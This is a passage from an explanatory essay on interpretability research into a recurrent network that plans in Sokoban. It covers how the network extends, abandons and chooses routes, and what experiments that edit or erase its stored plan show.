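On large boards, the activations for a route weaken as it gets longer and fade before it is complete. On a 40×40 board, the network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. This probably explains why thinking steps could not help the agent solve large zig-zag levels, since more updates can't complete a route if the signal fades first. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 instead of 15×15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The training levels never required longer routes, so the learned weights are strong enough only for small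 boards.

### How the network abandons a dead end

The two numbers that a layer keeps per square and channel are a stored value *c* and an output *h*, which is what the maps show. At tick *n*, the layer updates them as follows:

*c*ₙ = *f* · *c*ₙ₋₁ + *i* · *j*

*h*ₙ = *o* · tanh(*c*ₙ)

Here *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* are the layer's learned gates, with *f* and *j* between 0 and 1 and *i* and *o* between −1 and 1. The network can therefore suppress a move in two ways. It can bring *j* close to 0, which keeps new content out of the square, or change the sign of *o*, which can turn a positive output negative.

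The extension kernels pass negative outputs along a route just as they pass positive activation. Taufeeque and colleagues trace this in a 20×20 level where a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction and can go straight up or turn left. It goes straight because the linear kernels are stronger, then hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall. There the *o* gate becomes strongly negative. The negative activation spreads back along the dead end and weakens the straight route at the junction, so the left turn becomes active instead. The new route then meets the one growing from the box.

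To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The network no longer abandoned the dead end, and its plan led straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues also ran the test on 512 levels. They looked for squares whose plan activation fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighboring square's activation had turned negative, and made the neighbor's activation positive. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, including choosing between directions and avoiding deadlocks, which are positions in which a box can no longer reach a target. Backtracking along a route is therefore only one of the processes that change the near-term plan.

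### Choosing between two equal routes

A route can also disappear because another replaces it. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, the target lies below and to the right of the box. Pushing the box down and then right takes as many moves as pushing it right and then down. The table counts ticks from the start of the level.

| Tick | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square |
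| 3–5 | The extension kernels lengthen both routes and add turns, while "down" and "right" suppress each other |
| 6 | "Down" has won on the box's square |
| 7–8 | The extension kernels finish the remaining parts of the plan |

The choice at tick 6 comes from what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Kernels between the short-term channels subtract each direction's activation from the others on the same square, so a small lead grows with every update. In this level, slightly larger weights break the tie in favor of "down". This subtraction doesn't apply to the long-term channels, so a move planned for much later can coexist with a different move planned for now.

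A simplified model with invented numbers shows how quickly this can settle a near-tie. Let *d* and *r* be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square, and let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each update computes

*d*′ = σ(8(*d* − *r*)) and *r*′ = σ(8(*r* − *d*)).

The activations start at 0.52 and 0.48, then become 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.22, then 0.99 and 0.01. If we delete the subtraction, so that *d*′ = σ(8*d*) and *r*′ = σ(8*r*), both activations rise to about 0.98 after one update and stay high.

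Taufeeque and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in the real network by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. The network then kept both routes active instead of settling on one. These kernels are therefore necessary for the choice, at least in this level.

The timing also shows that the network can act before its plan is complete. It normally makes its first move after tick 3, before it has settled on one of the two routes in this level. This is harmless if the agent only has to walk toward the box, but in a critical state, a push at that moment could lose the level.

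### From the route to a move

The network must also turn a planned box route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, shifted one square up. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk from the agent to the box.

Four grid next-action channels, one per direction, then select the move planned for the agent's current square. Agent-movement signals for each direction suppress the grid next-action channels for the other three, so normally only one is strongly active. A pooling operation copies that channel's signal to every square of the matching pooled next-action channel. The small output network reads the pooled channels after the last tick. Editing either the grid or the pooled channels almost always changes the move.

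After the move, the encoder detects the agent and any pushed box on their new squares and adds activation there with the opposite sign to the plan's. This deletes the step the agent has just taken and leaves the rest of the route for the network to continue from.

### Where reflexes enter

Part of this process fits the definition of a reflex, because the encoder's first pieces of route depend only on the current board and not on any represented future move. These pieces appear almost immediately, and later ticks lengthen, redirect or remove them, which is consistent with reflexes and planning both feeding one shared plan. The encoder also feeds into every layer at every tick, so it continues to influence the plan after the first draft.

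Other reflexes may operate in the 21 unlabeled channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call heuristics. They report that these channels' activations are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels, but in their list of channels they describe the same group as not very useful. Both descriptions could be right if the channels rarely change a move but some of those changes happen in critical states.

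It isn't clear that all of these channels are reflexes. To check their labels, the researchers tried to reconstruct each channel from features of the level with a linear model. Using only visible features, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, the reconstructions of the unlabeled channels had an average correlation of 15.5% with the real activations. Adding the future moves of the boxes and the agent raised this to 40.2%. For the box-movement channels, it raised the correlation from 20.8% to 66.4%. The researchers' notes also include guesses about what some unlabeled channels represent, such as faint horizontal moves or box moves that end on a target. Some of these channels may therefore be parts of the planner that nobody yet understands. However, a good reflex would also correlate with future moves, because it would often favor the move that the agent goes on to make.

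Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabeled channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. This gives the claim some support but doesn't establish the causal route, since a path channel could predict a move that another channel had caused. The architecture provides some further support, because the output network takes input only from the top layer, which contains two of the 21 unlabeled channels. The other 19 have to act through other channels, but these could be the next-action channels instead of the path channels.

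If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the planner and the reflexes share one plan. In the network they describe, a reflex strengthens or weakens directions in the path channels. The extension kernels carry that change along the route, the winner-takes-all mechanism selects a direction, and the next-action channels read the result. If the planner and the reflexes were rival controllers, each would recommend a move and another mechanism would choose between them.

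In the corridor trap, for example, a reflex that keeps corridor entrances open might add negative activation to the push that would block the entrance. If that signal were strong enough, another direction would win on the box's square, and the agent would push the box out of the way. The plan would determine the move, but the reflex would have determined that part of the plan, so there would be no single answer to which one controlled the agent.

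Researchers could test whether reflexes share the plan by cutting the connections from the unlabeled channels to the next-action channels while keeping those to the path channels. If reflexes act only through the plan, this should change almost no moves. If it changed many, especially in critical states, the reflexes would have their own route to the action, which would count against a shared plan. So would a settled plan that gives one direction on the agent's square while the agent moves in another.

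In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that editing the plan for a box seemed to change its path only when the new push would not lead to a simple deadlock. A separate controller might have blocked the bad pushes, but the researchers suggest that the edits failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others. Reading the path channels after such an edit would help to tell which explanation is right. With a shared plan, the edited direction should disappear from the path channels before the agent moves, but if a separate controller blocked the push, the direction would stay there without affecting the move.

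The known mechanisms don't explain everything that influences the plan. Routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is better. The agent also sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how or when it switches. This gap is important because many critical states depend on the order in which the agent moves the boxes. The known mechanisms explain how the network finds a route for one box much better than they explain how it coordinates all four.

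### Is the algorithm a search?

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process counts as search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used the term to mean comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes, and they tentatively concluded that the network does not do this. They saw it replace one plan with another but found no sign that it represented competing plans at the same time. A probe they trained to read out the value of each plan also failed. They noted that their other results were compatible both with search and with a network that keeps improving a single plan.

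Bush and colleagues thought the network's planning strongly resembled parallelized bidirectional search, which extends several routes at once from both the start and the goal. They based this on plans that their probes decoded from their own copy of the network. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious but impossible route and changed to a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target, or adapted when the researchers made walls appear or disappear during play. These are selected examples, and they show how the plan changed but not what computation changed it.

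The path channels explain much of that computation. In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm, and each has a rough counterpart in the DRC.

| Component | In a typical search program | In the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | A complete description of each position under consideration | Directions marked on squares, separately for each box |
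| Transition model | Rules that give the position after each move | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Choice of what to explore | A heuristic, such as estimated distance to the goal | Straight before turning, with a tendency toward nearby boxes and targets |
| Choice of plan | The value of each plan's predicted result | The strongest activation on a square |

In the level with two equal routes, the network represents both alternatives at the same time, which the 2024 paper had failed to find. The earlier method may have made them hard to detect, because the group trained its probes on data that excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming. In the equal-routes level, the network settles on one route by the end of the second step. A probe for the value of a plan might likewise fail if no single place in the network holds that value. In the path channels,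 something like a value is spread over all the squares of a route and changes as activation moves along it.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether these activations evaluate outcomes. They carry some information about outcomes, since a route that hits a wall receives negative activation and disappears. But they don't seem to measure the length of a route, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn. Both routes reached the target, and the network kept the longer one because it arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

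The network therefore appears to select the route that connects first, or most strongly, rather than the one with fewer moves. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because routes grow at a limited speed. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths in a similar way. It explores nearer positions before more distant ones and can stop at the first path that reaches the goal, without comparing the lengths of complete paths. Computer scientists call this algorithm a search, but it fits the 2024 definition poorly because it never assigns values to competing plans. The dispute is therefore partly about how strict the definition should be.

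The group's wording has varied. The 2025 title uses the terms "learned search" and "value function", but the conference version's title uses neither. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" in the abstract of that version. In the slides for their conference presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and they list "sort of a value function" among the parts they identified.

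Comparing routes for a single box is also not enough, because a good route for one box can make the level impossible for another. A thorough evaluation would have to consider the boxes together, and the corridor levels suggest that the network does this to some extent. In those levels, the losing push is already a complete route at the start, but the network drops it once the route from the far box reaches the entrance. A rule that always keeps the first complete route cannot explain this. Some signal must link the two boxes, either by evaluating the push's consequences or by a simpler learned rule against blocking a planned route. Even the simpler rule would use represented future moves, so it would belong to the planner, not the reflexes. Researchers could look for this signal by tracing which channels reduce the activation of the losing push just before the plan changes.

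## Editing the plan to see whether behavior follows

The Sokoban network marks a route on the board, extends it, and sometimes replaces it before the agent moves. If this route determines where the agent goes, changing it should send the agent somewhere else. Researchers have tested this by editing the DRC(3,3)'s activations while it plays. Many edits redirect the agent or a box. The edits that fail may show that something other than the plan also influences the move.

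### Two ways to edit a square

Both steering methods use a linear probe's vector, *w*, for the desired answer, such as "a box will leave this square to the right". The dot product of *w* and the activations on a square, *g*, is the probe's reading for that answer. Bush and colleagues add the vector to the activations, *g*′ = *g* + *w*, which raises the reading by ‖*w*‖², whatever it was before. If *w* has length 2, a reading of 1 becomes 5 and a reading of −6 becomes −2. An edit that is strong enough on one square can therefore be too weak on another.

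Taufeeque and colleagues add just enough of their probe's vector *p* to raise the reading *h*·*p* to a set value α. When the reading is below α, they add (α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖² times *p*. For example, if *p* has length 2, the reading is −6 and α is 10, they add 4*p*. They also set the readings for the other directions and for "never" to zero, so that the square no longer signals its old direction. They report that standard difficult levels require this more precise method, whereas Bush and colleagues tested theirs on levels built for the purpose.

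### Diverting the agent and a box onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. In another 25, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these levels to make 200 in each set. Without edits to its plan, the agent chooses the short option.

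The researchers combined two edits to make the agent choose the long route. At every time step, they added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had made the first move along it. They edited one layer at a time, using five separately trained probes, and ran the same test with random vectors of similar length. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

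| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the agent, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Diverting the agent, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Diverting a box, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Diverting a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success varied widely. When used to divert the agent in layer 3, they succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the five attempts. At least one random vector must therefore have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Some disturbances on the short path may be enough to keep the agent off it, whatever they represent. The box results in layer 3 are clearer, because random vectors almost never worked there.

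The edits also changed the plan on squares that were not edited directly. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, they added a direction only at the start of the long route, yet the plan decoded after four steps follows that route. The network filled in the rest, as expected from its extension kernels. An edit that changed only the next move would not have this effect.

However, the edits succeeded less often when the researchers left out the "never" vectors, which suppressed the short route. The drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two differently, relying more on squares to avoid when it plans the agent's path.

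### Changing the decision in the corridor trap

The corridor levels provide a test in critical states. With extra thinking time, the agent avoids blocking the corridor, but a reflex that needs information from the far end could also require that time. Bush and colleagues therefore tried to replace the thinking time with an edit to the plan, using 200 corridor levels that the agent fails without thinking steps.

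One edit marked the target square at the corridor entrance as one that the agent would later step onto on its way in, without specifying how to push the near box. The researchers repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved that box. In layer 2, the edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve levels that it otherwise always failed.

The agent's representation of its future walk can therefore change an irreversible push. A reflex that uses only the board cannot explain the difference, because the board was the same with and without the edit. The agent's usual failures in these levels also don't show a reflex overriding a good plan. In the similar levels with the longest corridor, the plan decoded before any thinking time already contains the losing push.

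Another edit marked the direction in which the agent should push the near box to clear the entrance. In layer 2, this worked no better than a random vector, but in layer 3 it worked much better than the edit to the agent's walk. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the boxes' routes in layer 3. If they are right, these layers are a good place to look for the unidentified signal that links the far box's route to the near box's push.

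### Edits on ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues used Boxoban's hard levels, which were not designed to include a second route. At each time step, they edited the plan at the square occupied by a box or the agent, then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. They searched for the edit strength with the largest effect, which was α = 30 for box directions and α = 10 for agent directions.

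They report an average score, which counts every attempted direction separately, and a best-case score, which counts a state as a success if at least one of three alternative directions works without causing a simple deadlock. In a later study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly, without a probe, on 10,000 moves. They counted a success if the agent took any alternative action, so their results are comparable to the best-case score.

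| What the researchers edited | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction, with a probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, with a probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box-movement channels | – | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | – | 53.2% |
| Both kinds of movement channel | – | 88.1% |
| Grid next-action channels | – | 98.9% |
| Pooled next-action channels | – | 99.7% |

The best-case score was meant to account for edits that fail because they would cause a deadlock. But three attempts are more likely to include a success than one, whatever causes the failures. If each box edit independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work in 1 − 0.507³, or 87%, of states. The same calculation for agent edits gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The large difference between the average and best-case scores is therefore not evidence that deadlocks cause most failures.

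The best-case score for boxes is slightly below 87%, which suggests that failures may cluster in certain states. In those states, a reflex might control the move, or every alternative might be blocked or cause a deadlock.

Agent edits have much less effect here than in the levels with two paths. Differences between the tests could explain this. Bush and colleagues edited many squares repeatedly and provided another path that also solved the level, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, often pointed the agent in a worse direction, and used a different copy of the network. The wiring could also contribute, because the network derives many of the agent's moves from the boxes' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from small test levels that the network prioritizes box directions over agent directions.

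Editing the agent-movement channels directly raised the best-case score from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute such improvements to a weakness of probes, which also give weight to channels that correlate with a move without causing it. They think the agent score remained fairly low because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they did not exclude pushes. Box edits raised the score only from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the margins of error overlap. The comparison is also rough because the later study mostly used medium-difficulty levels.

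The scores near 99% provide little evidence about the plan, because next-action channels lie just before the output. Changing them would change the move whether a plan or a reflex had set them. The gap between these scores and the 88.1% for movement channels is more informative, because it shows that in roughly a tenth of cases the agent could have taken another action, but editing its route and the boxes' routes was not enough to produce one.

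### Why some edits fail

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits to a box's direction seemed to fail if they led to a simple deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box would later have to come off that wall to reach the target. The agent also usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing.

In one nearly empty level, the researchers edited the box's planned direction for the first four steps, and the agent followed each edit. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the network switched to a shorter route. In another level, the agent could walk to a box by two equally good paths. Editing the plan toward one path on the first step alone was enough to make the agent follow it.

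One explanation for the deadlock results is that a reflex guards against deadlocks. A box pushed against a wall can then only slide along it, so the push usually makes the puzzle unsolvable unless there is a target beside that wall. The network could learn to recognize this from the board without representing any future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" when they discuss negative activations in the short-term path channels. If a reflex acts in those channels, it changes the plan itself and doesn't need to override it.

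Replanning could also explain the deadlocks. During the updates before each move, the network can discard a route that runs into an obstacle, so it would stop favoring a push from which no route reaches a target. Replanning also fits the finding that, after the edits stopped, the imposed path lasted when the alternative was equally good but not when a shorter route was available. It would also explain why Bush and colleagues had to keep suppressing the short route.

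Replanning is the simpler explanation for the agent's return to better routes, since the network clearly can revise a plan. A reflex alone could also send the agent back in its preferred direction, because it would respond to the board as soon as the edits stopped. But a reflex would not explain the long route that the network filled in after an edit at the route's start.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that contradictory information left on the unedited squares may have made the network malfunction, which could explain both patterns. The results of Bush and colleagues partly support this. Marking more squares of the long route raised the success rate when their edits were weak. It lowered the rate when the edits were strong, probably because the activations became too different from any that occurred in training.

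However, a general malfunction should produce erratic moves, but in these failures the agent's moves look sensible. It avoids deadlocks and finds shorter routes. The leftover information may therefore help the network replan by preserving pieces of the original route, from which the extension kernels can rebuild the rest. If so, contradictory squares and replanning are part of the same process.

It is still unclear whether a reflex prevents the deadlocks. Researchers could test this by editing every square of a route that leads to a deadlock, so that the whole route is consistent. If the agent then followed the route, the earlier failures were likely caused by incomplete edits. If it didn't, researchers could use the path channels to distinguish a reflex from replanning. A reflex that detects the deadlock from the board should suppress the bad push almost immediately, while replanning should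 remove the route gradually, starting where it meets the obstacle. Edited routes of the same length that don't lead to a deadlock would serve as a control.

A different level could separate the two explanations more directly. Suppose a wall has only one target beside it, and a second box must fill that target. Pushing the first box against the wall loses the level, but a simple reflex would allow the push because it detects a target there. If the agent refused an edit directing the first box toward the wall only when its plan assigned the target to the second box, the refusal would depend on the future moves represented in the plan.

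### Smaller and feedforward networks

The evidence from other Sokoban networks is thinner. A probe on the DRC(1,1) predicts future box movements with an F1 of 72.3%. It predicts nearby moves well but is less accurate on distant ones than a probe on the DRC(3,3).

In the ResNet, a probe on the best single layer reaches an F1 of 63.9%, compared with 84.5% for a probe on all layers together. Taufeeque and colleagues think different layers may compute different parts of the plan. They describe the plans in both networks as causal. Their own definition of a causally represented plan requires edits, but they report none and support the claim with prediction scores instead. In slides for a talk, Bush and colleagues describe their evidence that a ResNet plans across its layers as preliminary.

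Edits to a ResNet would also need a different interpretation, because the network computes its plan afresh before every move. An edit disappears unless the researcher repeats it, so if the agent returned to its original route, that would show only that the network has no memory between moves, not that it had revised the imposed plan.

### Being able to change a move and normally deciding it

A strong edit to the plan can change the move even in states where the plan doesn't normally decide it. For example, if the agent chooses the direction with the highest total signal from the plan and a reflex, a large enough edit to the plan's signal can outweigh the reflex.

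| State | Reflex | Natural plan | Normal move | Edited plan | Move after the edit | Move without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Left, 6 | Left, 2 | Left | Right, 10 | Right | Left |
| Corridor entrance | Left, 1 | Right, 4 | Right | Left, 10 | Left | Left |

The edit succeeds in both states, and a steering score counts the two successes equally. But the agent needs the plan to move right at the corridor entrance, whereas it would move left on the open floor even without a plan.

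Edits closer in strength to the network's own plan signals would be more informative. Researchers could copy activations from a moment when the network planned the other direction, or find the smallest α that changes the move and compare it with readings from normal play. In the example, a natural plan signal of 2 for "right" on the open floor could not outweigh the reflex's 6 for "left", but a natural signal of 4 for either direction at the corridor entrance would decide the move.

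The published averages from ordinary levels also combine easy and critical states, so they can't show whether the plan has more influence in one kind than in the other. The levels with two routes do show that the plan can redirect the agent when the choice adds only a few steps, and the corridor levels show that it can do so in critical states. But even separate averages wouldn't show whether the agent needs the plan in easy states, where a natural plan might be strong enough to change the move but unnecessary for producing it. To find that out, researchers have to remove the plan and see whether the move stays the same.

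## Removing the plan to see what remains

Taufeeque and colleagues erased the plan stored in their Sokoban network but left intact the parts that build plans, so the network could start a new plan before each move. It then solved far fewer levels, though still more than luck would explain.

### Erasing the stored plan

For a chosen group of channels in the DRC(3,3), the researchers replaced the contents carried over from earlier moves with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. If *F* stands for the three ticks of one time step and *i*ₜ₋₁ for the encoded previous position, the chosen channels received their part of

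*s*′ₜ₋₁ = *F*(0, *i*ₜ₋₁).

The network then ran its usual three ticks on the current position. The researchers presumably repeated the replacement before every move, since they measured its effect on whole levels. The chosen channels lost everything the network had worked out before the previous observation, but they still held the results of six ticks of computation.

Routes can grow by about two squares per tick, so six ticks are enough for a substantial plan on a board 8 squares wide. This ablation therefore leaves an agent that still plans but has to keep starting over, rather than one that runs on reflexes alone.

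The researchers tested three groups of channels on medium levels. The last two columns give the share of levels the network would still solve under two interpretations of the published drop.

| Channels that lose their stored contents | Published drop in solve rate | Still solved, if the drop is a proportion | Still solved, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 | 32% | 19% |
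| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4 | 45% | 35% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 | 69% | 66% |

The drops are the same in the paper's first version, from 2025, and in the revision, which has the title Taufeeque and colleagues used when they published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The revision describes them as percentage drops compared with the original network, which could mean percentage points or proportions of the original solve rate. Another ablation in the paper produced a drop of 100%, with no levels solved. The intact network solves only 76.6% of medium levels, as Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, so its solve rate cannot fall by 100 percentage points. The drops are therefore probably proportions, which would mean that the network without its stored plan solves about a third of medium levels.

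The random selection controls for the number of channels, since there are more path channels than other channels. With 37 channels in each group, erasing path channels reduces performance about four times as much as erasing the others, so most of what the network needs to remember is in the plan.

### What the drops measure

This ablation leaves reflexes intact wherever they are, because reflexes need nothing from earlier moves. The small effect of erasing the other channels therefore doesn't mean that reflexes matter little. The next-action channels, for example, belong to the group of 37, and editing them changes almost every move. But erasing their history does little harm, because the network fills them again before each move.

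The 10.5% drop suggests instead that some channels outside the plan carry useful information from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues think some of this information is used by heuristics for selecting moves. The information might also include which box the agent is working on, which would help explain how the agent switches between boxes.

Solving a third of medium levels is a better result than it sounds, because the memoryless network that Guez and colleagues used to select these levels solved none of them. That network made only one layer update per move, whereas the DRC makes 18 in six ticks. Some of the remaining successes probably come from plans that the DRC completes in that time. Others may come from better reflexes, since the DRC is also a generally stronger network.

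The ResNet, which has no memory either, solves 59.4% of medium levels. A network trained without a stored plan can therefore do much better than the DRC does when researchers suddenly remove its plan. Training did not push the DRC to finish a plan quickly when it could continue the plan on the next move. The drop is better evidence of how much this network relies on its memory than of how much memory Sokoban requires.

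### From lost levels to changed moves

The solve rate also doesn't determine how many moves the ablation changes. In the model used for the earlier 30-move example, a network that chooses correctly with probability *p* in each of *c* critical states solves a share *p*ᶜ of its levels. If the DRC keeps 42.4% of its former successes without its stored plan, then *p*ᶜ = 0.424.

| Critical states per level | Accuracy in each | Wrong moves per level, on average | Share of 30 moves |
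|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.58 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.82 | 2.7% |

The average stays below one wrong move per level, however many critical states there are. The measured drop is therefore consistent with a stored plan that changes either only 2% or 3% of the moves or most of them, if the other changes are harmless.

These calculations assume that every failure comes from an irreversible mistake, but a forgetful agent could also fail by repeatedly changing course. It might head toward one box, lose the plan that sent it there, turn toward another, and repeat this until the level ends at step 120, without ever making the level unsolvable. Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by checking whether each failed level was still solvable when time ran out. If most were, the stored plan would matter mainly for keeping the agent on course, and its role in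 critical states would be smaller than the drop suggests.

### Damage and compensation

The ablation with the 100% drop probably damaged the network instead of just removing information. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the network's computation with their average values at the first tick of every time step, in all three layers. Replacing the stored value *c* lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and replacing the forget gate *f* lowered it by 2.7%. When they replaced the output *h* or any of the other three gates, the network solved nothing.

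An average over many positions doesn't correspond to any real position. A channel that marks targets, for instance, would be faintly active over much of the board instead of strongly active on a few squares. The network never encountered such activations in training, so it may respond to them erratically. Erasing the stored plan from the path channels disrupts the network less because it substitutes values the network computed itself, and the network still solves about a third of the levels. The comparison isn't exact, since erasing the plan leaves 37 channels untouched, but unfamiliar activations probably contributed to the complete collapse.

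The gentler method can also cause some damage. It leaves the path channels with a plan at most two time steps old, while the other channels still reflect a longer history. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this kind of contradictory information made the network malfunction after some of their edits. But erasing the 37 other channels creates a similar mismatch and causes a loss of only 10.5%, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain most of the 57.6% loss.

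An ablation can also have too little effect if other parts of the network compensate for the loss. The DRC has several channels for each direction and a version of the plan in every layer, so intact path channels might restore the erased information. If they do, erasing 37 of the 59 path channels should do disproportionately little harm.

The published figures allow a rough check of this. If each erased path channel multiplied the solve rate by the same factor, that factor would be 0.424^(1/59), or about 0.986. Erasing 37 channels would then leave 0.424^(37/59), or about 58%, of the original solve rate. That is a drop of 42%, close to the measured 41.3%. There is no sign that the 22 intact channels compensated for the erased ones, but two measurements cannot rule it out, because the intact channels could have helped in some levels and conflicted with the fresh plan in others.

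Compensation by other channels is harder to rule out. When the researchers erase all 59 path channels, the 21 unlabeled channels keep their contents, and some of them may hold unrecognized parts of the plan. If so, the true effect of losing the plan is larger than 57.6%. Erasing the memory of all 96 channels would rule out this compensation.

Deleting the path channels altogether, and not just their history, could also cut off the reflexes, since the wiring suggests that reflexes influence moves through these channels. The agent would then stop playing sensibly, and an observer might wrongly credit the planner with everything the agent had done before.

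### Agents with a built-in planner

Much of this difficulty disappears when the planner is a separate component that programmers can switch off without damaging the rest of the agent. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search in it. They compared versions that used the search for different purposes and found that planning helped most during learning, where it improved both the policy and the data the agent learned from. Shallow search was usually enough, except in the hardest reasoning tasks. An agent may therefore need planning to learn good responses but much less of it to use them. In *Thinker* (2023), Chung, Anokhin and Krueger trained agents to try out imaginary actions in a learned model before each real one, and varied the number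 of imaginary steps. But an agent trained with fewer steps may develop better reflexes to compensate, so comparing these agents doesn't show how much any one of them relies on its planner. A similar shift from planning to reflexes could have happened inside the DRC during training, but nobody can switch off its planner as cleanly.

### Counting changed moves in easy and critical states

The published drops are averages over medium levels, so they don't show whether the stored plan matters more on harder levels or in critical states. Finding out would require an experiment that compares individual moves.

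In Sokoban, a program could identify the critical states exactly. Four identical boxes can occupy the 64 squares of the playable area in 635,376 ways, and the agent can stand on any of the other 60 squares. That gives at most about 38 million states per level, and walls reduce the number considerably. The program could work backward from the solved states and mark every state from which a solution is still possible. A marked state is critical if at least one available move leads to an unmarked one.

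Many of these states would be uninformative because no competent agent would consider the losing move, such as pushing a box into an empty corner. The best test cases resemble the corridor trap, where the losing push brings a box closer to a target. Researchers could pair each of these with an easy state from the same part of a level in which the agent also pushes a box. They should also match the pairs by how strongly the intact network favors its move. When it favors a move only slightly, any disturbance may change the move, so unmatched pairs could make the plan look more important in one kind of state just because the network favors its moves less strongly there.

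The intact network would first solve each level. At every paired state along its solution, researchers would erase its memory, record which move it then ranks highest, restore the memory and continue along the original path. This would keep mistakes from accumulating, so each state would count separately. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that once the DRC has made a level unsolvable, it walks in cycles until time runs out, so letting the agent carry on after a mistake would produce misleading counts.

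The cleanest way to erase the memory would be to empty all 96 channels. The network starts every level with an empty memory, so this would be like starting a new level from the current position. It would avoid both the unfamiliar averages and the mismatch between old and new contents, and no unlabeled channel could preserve the plan. The network would then have three ticks before it moved.

If emptying the memory changed many moves in critical states and few in easy ones, the stored plan would matter mainly where mistakes are fatal. If it changed moves equally often in both, the plan would have no special role in critical states, at least by this measure. In easy states, researchers would also have to check whether a changed move made the solution longer, since the agent often has several equally good options.

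Researchers could also empty the memory, give the network one or more thinking steps, and record when it returns to its original move. A simple reflex should bring the move back within the first three ticks, while a plan that spans much of the board should take longer. The longest corridor levels, for example, required 12 ticks, including those of the move itself. If the original move generally took longer to return in critical states than in easy ones, it would depend more on accumulated computation in the critical states.

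A slow reflex could also take several ticks if it needed information from distant squares. Erasing selected channels in the corridor levels, after the network has had enough thinking steps to choose the winning push, would help rule this out. If erasing the path channels brings back the losing push and erasing the 37 other channels does not, the slow-arriving information was in the plan. If only erasing the other channels brings it back, a reflex that gathers information outside the plan becomes more likely.

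None of these erasures could distinguish a reflex from a planner that finishes within three ticks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to set the extension kernels to zero, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the kernels that choose between "down" and "right". The encoder would still mark the first pieces of a route, but nothing would lengthen them. These kernels also build the agent's path to a box, so the agent might not reach one without them. The test would therefore work best in states where the agent already stands beside the box and only has to choose a push.

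### Comparing early and late copies

Repeating the experiment on copies of the network saved during training would show whether the stored plan becomes less important. The mechanism that selects one direction over the others appears early. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the average weight *a* with which each direction's channels strengthen themselves and the average weight *b* with which they affect other directions. Their measure of the mechanism is

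(*a* − *b*) / (|*a*| + |*b*|).

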